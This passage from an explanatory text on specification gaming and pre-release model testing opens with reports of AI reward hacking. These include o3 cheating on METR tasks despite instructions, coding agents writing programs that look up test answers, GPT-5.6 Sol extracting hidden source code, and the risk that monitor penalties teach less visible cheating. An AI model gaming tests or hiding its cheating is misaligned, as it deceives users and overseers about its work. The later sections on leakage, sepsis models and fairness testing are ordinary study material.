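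METR detected this kind of reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated every time. METR suggests that the scoring program was easier to exploit on RE-Bench because o3 could see all of it, but those tasks may also have been harder.

Ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain these results. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably defended its behaviour. On one task, METR added an instruction not to cheat, but this made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that the scenario was contrived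 and that o3 may have treated it as a test.

The models receive no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so METR thinks they learned to cheat earlier, during training on similar tasks that rewarded cheating. If so, the original failure was in specification, and the cheating later generalised to tasks whose instructions prohibited it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigates why models game their specifications. It introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service assistant is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but can improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers.

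The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that developers had trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning, to reason through problems. The second model gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often than the first, depending on the pair. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, which fits the idea that models learn this behaviour from the tasks they train on. But part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to cheat.

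More reasoning did not solve the problem either. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning settings gamed their tasks somewhat more at the high setting, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Instructions helped more than in METR's test, substantially reducing gaming but not ending it. This may be because METR's instructions were more general, while these ruled out a particular loophole, which is possible only once somebody has found it.

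Larger programs give a coding agent more room to pass tests without meeting the user's needs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checked each feature separately. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The researchers measured

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

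where each *s* is the share of tests the program passed.

Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but some did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program required. For tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and failing every hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers instead of translating code.

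Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, because a programmer who honestly tried to build a database but couldn't make its parts work together would also produce a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the problem is limited skill. But even the strongest models had gaps, and a customer who saw only the visible tests could not have told a sound program from a broken one.

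METR warns that penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly, because this also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and then repairing them. This takes more work, but it corrects the original score instead of adding a penalty that the model can also learn to exploit.

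### When cheating spoils the measurement

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make the abilities of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

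The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years. Leaving out the cheating attempts makes the range this wide because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal the most about a strong model.

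METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the loopholes. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate is not fixed.

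METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model that appeared to cheat less in tests would be harder to interpret, since it might have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

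### Televisions, asthma and old gradings again

Broad training helps most when a narrow model fails for lack of common knowledge. Given the shopper's purchase history and a request to suggest something useful, a language model would probably choose the wall bracket without a special filter. If it checked the pneumonia model's graphs, it could probably spot, as the doctors did, that asthma should not make pneumonia less dangerous. These are generalisation failures, or misleading patterns that outside knowledge can expose.

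General knowledge can't replace particular facts. A language model has no more information than the shop's program about a television bought elsewhere, unless the shopper mentions it. It might suggest that a hospital treats asthma patients unusually well, but it would need that hospital's records to check. Broad training also doesn't reveal how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them.

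Specification failures can return in full once someone trains the model on the old target, such as customers' clicks for a shop or past readers' marks for Virginia Tech's essay reader. Broad knowledge may even help the model match that target more closely.

The shop could avoid this by giving the model instructions instead of training it further on clicks or marks. But it would still need to check whether customers found the suggestions useful, and if it did so by counting clicks, it would be choosing its instructions by the same flawed measure.

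## Testing a model before release

A team can start testing before it trains a model, because it already has a goal, a proposed target and a set of records. It should examine the target first, because most later checks compare the model's outputs with the recorded labels, and a model that copies a biased panel's labels can pass them.

### Would a perfect prediction help?

The team can start by writing down what people want from the system, which recorded quantity the model will predict, and who produced the labels. For St George's, the entries would have been "applicants who will make good doctors", "the panel's grading" and "the panel".

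It also helps to note the conditions in which people produced the labels. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that automates a radiologist's work. The program predicts the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, but its designers want the one she would make on reflection.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) provide a fuller set of questions in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that predict something about a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The term covers a model that predicts applicants' first-year grades, but not one that imitates past admissions decisions. They note that a model of the second kind inherits every weakness of human judgement except inconsistency. They found 47 uses of predictive optimisation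 and studied eight that have serious consequences for people. The table describes four of these.

| System | What its users want to know | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated reports, within two years | Whether to investigate the family |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant is a risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release the defendant, and on what bail |
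| Navigate | Whether a student will drop out | Varies, for example enrolment the next autumn | Whether to offer the student help |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

Even if the target is close to the goal, a perfect prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues mention a student who is likely to leave college because she is moving to another city. Tutoring will do little for her, but it might keep a student who is failing his courses.

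Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students will leave. Of these, 60 are moving away and 40 are struggling. Tutoring would keep half of the struggling students and none of the others, and the college has 50 places. A perfect prediction identifies all 100 but gives the college no reason to prefer one to another. If it fills the places at random from the list, about 20 struggling students get tutoring and 10 of them stay. The college really needs an estimate of the difference tutoring would make to a student with inputs *x*:

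$$P(\text{leaves} \mid x, \text{no tutoring}) - P(\text{leaves} \mid x, \text{tutoring})$$

If the college could predict how each student would do with and without tutoring, it could tutor all 40 struggling students and keep 20. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* argues for predicting what would happen under each possible decision. Such predictions are harder to make because the college needs evidence from similar students, some tutored and some not.

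The college could also keep 20 students by doubling the number of places and using the original prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) makes the more general point that better predictions are only one way to improve results, and that expanding access or making the help more effective may achieve more. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced failures to appear in court, an option that a court may overlook if it only tries to predict who will miss a hearing.

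Wang and colleagues raise six further objections. The target may not match the goal, the training data may not resemble the cases in use, and the outcome may be too hard to predict. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, people may have no way to challenge a decision, and they may change their behaviour to improve their scores. The researchers turned the seven objections into 27 questions that a developer should answer before release. They argue that developers should have to justify these systems, rather than critics having to prove them harmful.

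Inaccuracy can be reason enough to reject a model even when its target is sensible. Wang and colleagues examine a proposal to use patients' predicted risk of death in deciding who gets a hip or knee replacement. Giving the riskiest 10% of operations to other patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who die within a year. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. A developer can calculate that ratio, but patients should have a say in whether it is acceptable.

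Wang and colleagues found evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems, but they graded it as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 cases, which they attribute partly to company secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the eight systems because their consequences are serious. The results support demanding answers from the makers of such systems, but provide less evidence about, for example, a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday. The researchers accept that such uses need less justification.

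### Asking people the same questions

Defenders of algorithms reply that human decisions should face these questions too. A panel of doctors can't measure who will make a good doctor either, and it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is often inconsistent, costly and biased. Sunstein and Gaffe say in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that algorithms generally forecast better than people.

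Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the health-cost study and the study of New York judges, adds that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in people. He writes in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times) that his team had already built a prototype that would fix the health algorithm, while training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

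A team should compare a model with whatever it would replace, but the comparison may not favour the model. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS predicted no more accurately than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. At St George's, the bias was in explicit rules that anyone could have edited, but staff knew about it for years and left it in place.

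There are also options besides a model or a panel. A university could hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, and so at least be open about how little it can predict. A public body could use simple published categories, as American states did when they gave groups such as health workers and older people priority for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Wang and colleagues point out that people could understand these rules, argue about them and plan around them. An opaque risk score might have targeted individual risk more precisely, but would have made all three much harder.

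Reviewing the task can reveal a specification failure before anyone spends money on training, but it can't show whether the model will learn the right pattern.

### Inputs that give away the answer

The team should next check the data for *leakage*, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* as a misleading relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship will be missing when the model is in use, so test scores are usually too high.

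In one example, researchers predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 patients have the condition and 240 of those take the drugs, which nobody else takes. A rule that diagnoses everyone who takes the drugs is right about 240 patients with the condition and 700 without it, an accuracy of 94%. At a clinic for people without a diagnosis, nobody takes the drugs yet, so the rule would miss every case.

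Testing on held-back records would not reveal this problem, because those patients take the drugs too. Someone has to find out when each input enters the record and compare that with the time of the decision. This takes knowledge of the hospital as well as of statistics. An input that predicts the answer almost perfectly by itself is especially suspect.

Leakage can also occur when every input is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. Some studies have no separate test set, or have duplicate records in the training and test sets. Other researchers put different images of the same patient in both sets, then claim that the model works for new patients. In one autism study, researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

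A less obvious error is to choose the inputs using all the records, including those held back for the test. If there are 100 patients and 10,000 inputs generated by coin tosses, the best input will match the diagnosis in about 69 patients by luck. If a researcher picks that input and then holds back 20 patients, it will probably match about 69% of them too, although it would be right for only half of new patients. The researcher should have held back the 20 before choosing the input.

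Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews that found leakage in 17 fields of research, affecting 294 papers. They regard this as a lower bound, since most of the reviewers did not check the papers' code or data. They also repeated studies that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

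Leakage also affects systems in use. The makers of Allegheny County's screening tool compared its accuracy to that of a mammogram, but according to Wang and colleagues, they later found that leakage had made their original estimates too optimistic. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of research on cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that researchers fill in a *model info sheet*, whose 21 questions require them to explain why each kind of leakage is absent. The sheet would not have helped with the asthma rule. Doctors know whether a patient has asthma when she arrives, so asthma is a legitimate input, and the pattern in the outcomes was real.

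### Later periods and other places

The team should test the model on cases similar to those it will meet after release. The simplest way is to train it on older records and test it on newer ones, because after release it will also have to predict cases newer than its training data. If the records are split at random, the model can learn from cases that came after the ones it has to predict. Testing on newer records can reveal changes that have already happened, but not future ones.

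Testing a model in other places can expose patterns that hold only where it was trained. This is necessary even when the training set is very large and varied. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use before trial, which was trained on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so the tool's thresholds are badly wrong there and too many people go to jail.

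The best-known recent example of external validation involves a model that warned hospital staff which patients might develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold the model, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The paper reports an AUC of 0.63, when guessing would score 0.5.

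Part of the difference came from how sepsis was labelled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The researchers wanted to know when a patient became ill. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different definition of sepsis, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

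The model may also have had a form of leakage. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe because they already suspect sepsis. A warning that follows the prescription may be correct but of little use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

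### The second sepsis model

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. For each system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then checked how many of the flagged patients developed sepsis.

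| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. On the same patients, the old model had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7–14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The new model did better at every site and every threshold.

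The table also shows why hospitals need local tests. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch that many. And a high AUC does not guarantee that most warnings are right. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases the model flags, *c* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and *p* the share of patients who have sepsis. The share of flagged patients who have it is

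$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

At Michigan, *s* was 0.60, *c* was 0.83 and *p* was 0.041, so 13% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. If sepsis were as rare there as at MetroHealth, and the model's error rates stayed the same, only 6% of the patients it flagged would have sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, warns that hospitals need to know how a model performs at the thresholds they will use, as well as its AUC.

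The table understates the burden on staff because it counts each visit only once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues considered every score separately, they found that staff would have had to respond to between 24 and 69 warnings to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeated alerts for the same patient would reduce that number.

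The researchers also checked whether the model was just detecting suspicions that doctors already had. They counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, since any of these suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the median time from the flag to the first of these orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites.

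The new model's results are harder to interpret because all four health systems had adjusted the model on their own records, so the study tested it in a new period but not in entirely new places. A hospital that installs the model without adjusting it might get worse results. The study also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

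The third is that the new model's alerts could have influenced the labels. A case counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. Staff received the new model's alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that made its prediction count as correct. The old model ran without alerting staff, so it had no such advantage. But sepsis rates stayed similar to earlier years, which suggests the effect was small.

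More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Hospitals may keep using a bad model even after external validation has shown its problems.

### Separate results for each group

An average can hide poor results for a small group, so the team should also report results for each group separately. But small groups give imprecise results. If a model is right about a share *a* of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

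$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In a hypothetical test, a university's model is correct for 45 of 50 applicants from one group, or 90%. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 82% or 98%. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the university would need to test the model on about 860 applicants from the group. If it receives only 50 a year, it won't have enough evidence to say that the model works as well for them as for other applicants.

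Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. A model that makes five errors among the 50 applicants is 90% accurate even if all five are rejections of people the panel accepted. If the panel accepted only ten, the model would have missed half of them.

The team must also decide which results should be equal across groups, because it usually can't equalise all of them. Suppose a court's model labels each defendant as high or low risk. In both of the following invented groups of 100 defendants, 80% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk.

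| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |

A high-risk mark means the same thing in each group. But among people who don't reoffend, the model wrongly marks 10 of 50 (20%) as high risk in the first group and 4 of 68 (6%) in the second. This happens because the first group reoffends more often. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, no adjustment to the model can avoid this conflict. If a company says only that its model is "fair", readers can't tell which of these measures it equalised.

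Measuring a model's accuracy separately for each group can reveal a shortcut that fails mainly for one group, such as photos of birds on unusual backgrounds. But if the labels reflect a prejudice, a model that repeats it will look equally accurate for every group.

### Swapping the names

A team can check a model for bias without labelled data by changing only the applicant's name, so that it suggests a different sex or ethnic origin, and running the application again. Researchers have long used a version of this test on people. Simanaitis (2019) quotes Mullainathan on a study in which researchers sent employers very similar CVs under names such as Jamal and Brendan, and applicants with Black-sounding names got fewer interviews. Researchers have to compare averages across many employers because an employer would notice the same CV arriving twice, but a program can process both versions of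 the same application.

Suppose a team swaps the names on 1,000 applications. In 950 cases the decision stays the same. In 40 cases it changes from accept to reject, and in 10 it changes from reject to accept. The 950 unchanged cases say nothing about the direction of any bias. If names had no overall effect in either direction, each of the 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 25 would be rejections. *McNemar's test* measures how far the result is from an even split:

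$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-10)^2}{40+10} = 18$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more about once in 45,000. The new names reduced the applicants' places by a net 30 in every 1,000 applications.

Most traditional models always give the same answer to the same application, so even one changed decision proves that the name affected that applicant's result. The statistic shows whether the pattern is likely to hold for other applicants. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so the team should also run the original applications twice to see how many decisions change without any edits.

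The test still misses bias that comes from information other than the name, such as the birthplaces that the St George's program used or the universities that counted heavily in GRADE. If a model doesn't use names but marks down applicants from certain birthplaces or universities, it will reject many of the people the test was meant to protect and still pass, because swapping the names won't change its decisions.

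The team could also swap birthplaces, but swapping schools is more difficult. An applicant's school may indicate something about her courses and grades as well as her background, so a changed decision would not necessarily be unfair. It can also be hard to write a believable application with a new name, birthplace, school and set of interests. To find indirect effects, the team would have to compare the model's decisions for real applicants from different groups and look for the inputs that explain the differences.

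### Tests written by hand

Swapping a name is an example of a *behavioural test*, which checks how a model responds to inputs chosen for a purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea from software engineering for programs that process language. Its method, CheckList, gives testers a list of language abilities to consider and software that generates many test cases from a template.

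*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples that any adequate model should get right. An *invariance test* changes a detail that should not affect the output, such as a name, and checks that the output stays the same. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should affect the output and checks that the output changes in the expected direction.

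The same tests work for other kinds of model. A shop could add a television to a customer's purchases and check that other televisions move down her list of recommendations. A hospital could add asthma to a pneumonia patient's record and check that her predicted risk does not fall. Joe Collier's change to a single application at St George's was a rough invariance test, and it exposed a problem that had gone unnoticed for years while the program's decisions closely matched the panel's.

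Ribeiro and colleagues found that CheckList helped even experienced teams. The team behind a commercial program that judges whether a text is positive or negative had already tested it extensively, but CheckList helped them find new bugs they could act on. In another study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. These results are for models from 2020. Today's language models would probably pass many of the same tests, but a team can write harder ones.

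Somebody has to think of a problem before testing for it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Passing tests also leaves some uncertainty about the behaviour they cover. A model that fails in 3% of relevant cases has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests chosen at random from all the relevant cases. Tests that people write themselves may be easier than real cases, so passing them can give even more false confidence.

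### Searching for groups that fail

A computer can search for problems that nobody thought to test for. If the test records include attributes such as age, hospital and type of scanner, a program can calculate the model's error rate for every combination and list the worst. For images or text without such attributes, the program can group cases that the model represents with similar internal numbers, and a person can then look for what the failing cases have in common. Testers can also train copies of the model with different random seeds and examine the cases on which the copies disagree.

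Such a search produces many false alarms because it makes many comparisons. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute and 760 defined by two. Even if the model were equally accurate for all 800, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 40 by chance. The team should therefore search one half of its test records and retest the flagged groups on the other half, where only about two of the 40 false alarms would be flagged again.

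The search also needs some records in which the misleading pattern fails. In the COVID-19 collections where an X-ray's source always matched the diagnosis, a model that recognised only the source would make no errors, so the search would find nothing. And a team can't use the search to learn whether the labels are wrong, because it counts any disagreement with them as an error.

### Explanations can miss the shortcut

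When a model is too complex to read, engineers often use a separate program to explain its outputs. *Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For an image, the scores usually appear as a *heatmap*, which highlights the areas that mattered most. *Concept activation* measures how strongly a user-specified idea, such as stripes, affects the output. *Training point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

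Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial clues to training images and confirmed that the models relied on those clues. The explanation methods were ineffective at revealing a clue to someone who did not already suspect it, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model was using a clue when it was not.

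A heatmap would not clearly reveal a model's reliance on blur, because it can show where the model found information but not what it found there. If it highlights the edge of a bird, the model may have used the shape of the wing or the contrast between the sharp bird and a blurred background. Concept activation could test for the blur directly, but only after someone had thought of blur as a possible cue.

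*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanation methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. It compares explanations of models that use a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. An engineer testing a single new model has no shortcut-free version to compare it with, so a method that does well in this experiment may be less useful in practice.

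An explanation is most useful when it suggests an experiment. If a heatmap highlights the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, the team can cover the token in a few hundred images and count how many predictions change. If the heatmap highlights the lungs, the model may still be using a difference between scanners that affects the whole image, and the team will need to test it on X-rays from another hospital to find out.

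## Trial use and legal checks before full release

Offline tests compare a model's outputs with past records. They can't show what people will do with the outputs or whether anybody will be better off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 students will leave a large college unless someone helps them. A model flags a share *s* of them, staff act on a share *a* of those flags, and the help works for a share *e* of the students who get it. If nobody would have helped them otherwise, the number who stay is

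$$1{,}000 \times s \times a \times e$$

If 1,000 students would otherwise leave, and the model flags 60% of them, staff act on 50% of the flags, and the help works for 10% of the students who get it, 30 students stay. An offline test measures only the first of these percentages. A better model that flags 80% of the students would keep 10 more, while persuading staff to act on every flag would keep 30 more. If the help doesn't work, no students stay because of the model, however accurate it is.

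A team can learn about the other two numbers by introducing the model in stages. The thresholds in this table are invented.

| Stage | Who is affected | What it measures | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nobody, because staff do not see the output | Accuracy on new cases, missing data, delays, number of alerts | AUC is below 0.80 after 1,000 cases |
| Limited pilot | One department | How staff use the output and how long it takes them | Staff ignore more than half of the warnings |
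| Randomised trial | People or sites chosen by chance | The difference the model makes to outcomes | Outcomes with the model are worse by a margin fixed in advance |
| Staged release | 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Rare problems | Serious complaints double |

### Running a model silently

In a *silent run*, also called shadow mode, the model scores real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see the scores. The scores therefore can't affect the decisions or the labels, whereas Epic's sepsis alerts might have.

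*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted whether infants had a kidney swollen by a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent run, no better than guessing. The silent run exposed this failure to generalise before it could affect anyone's treatment. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-run patients.

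A silent run can also expose a badly chosen set of training cases. *DEPLOYR* warns of researchers who exclude patients for reasons that become known only later. For instance, if they leave out everyone later transferred to another hospital, the test looks cleaner than real use, because the live model has to score those patients too.

The trial has to run long enough to include some variety. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers silently tested a model that predicts how long young heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, with results collected monthly, which makes gradual changes easier to spot.

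Checks should cover more than accuracy. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation sets targets relative to standard practice before it builds a model. Its evaluations also count the alerts per shift and the time staff need for each one.

A team that scores a silent run on the model's own target can't discover that the target is wrong. The 1979 comparison at St George's was close to a silent run, and the program did well because it agreed with the panel.

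### Pilots, trials and stopping rules

A pilot shows the output to a few real users, so the team can see whether admissions staff misread the scores, ignore them or stop reading files carefully. A pilot usually provides little evidence about outcomes, because a few hundred cases leave wide margins of error and the departments that volunteer may be unusually keen.

In a randomised trial, students are assigned at random to get the model or not, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. A college would need about 1,250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 75%. If seeing the scores might change how teachers treat all their students, the trial has to randomise whole schools, which requires even more students.

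The team should write down its stopping rule before the trial starts, because checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a model has no effect and the team tests for one at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance that at least one result looks significant is about 14%. Testing at about the 1.6% level each time brings the overall chance back to 5%. A team might reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare a benefit, since continuing with a dangerous model usually does more harm than pausing a safe one.

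Staged release is mainly useful for catching harms too rare to appear in a trial. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a release to 5,000 people has a 39% chance of including at least one such case, and a release to 50,000 has a 99% chance. Staged release helps only if the harmed person can report the harm and the team can quickly go back to the old system.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

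Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their school to predict the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled their risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade, aged about 13 or 14.

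The predictions were accurate enough to be useful, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. But among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of about 35% and non-white pupils about 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

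Comparing pupils who had different labels would not show whether the labels helped, because pupils with a high-risk label were in more trouble to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system gave a high-risk label if *u*, the predicted chance of graduating plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below that line were nearly identical, but only those below it had the label. The effect of the label is

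$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785\big]$$

where *Y*(high) is 1 if the pupil would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 otherwise, and *Y*(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label.

The estimated effect of the high-risk label was an increase of 4.8 percentage points in on-time graduation (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For the moderate-risk label, compared with low-risk, it was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the warnings may have helped a good deal or not at all. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cutoffs, 1,888 of them for the high-risk label, so it can't show whether the warnings helped pupils at much greater risk.

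Perhaps schools did too little with the labels. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that schools had no prescribed response to a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the help didn't work or pupils never received it.

An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 Midwestern schools lasted only a year. Perdomo and colleagues report that the system slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on other measures, such as suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, reports that the system also reduced course failure in the same trial. The fall in absence is encouraging, but absence is another proxy for graduation.

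Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. They argue that help which raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would do about as much good in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools would also be easier to act on. A state can, for example, give a school smaller classes or better facilities.

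That argument assumes the help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. School-level predictions would also miss struggling pupils at good schools. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that a more accurate model would have raised Wisconsin's graduation rates.

### A/B tests that use the model's own target

Online companies can run randomised trials far more easily than schools, and do so constantly. But if an A/B test counts the same thing the model was trained to increase, it can't reveal a specification failure. As before, let the target *Y* be the goal *G* plus a gap *D*. The effect of a new version on the target is then

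$$\Delta Y = \Delta G + \Delta D$$

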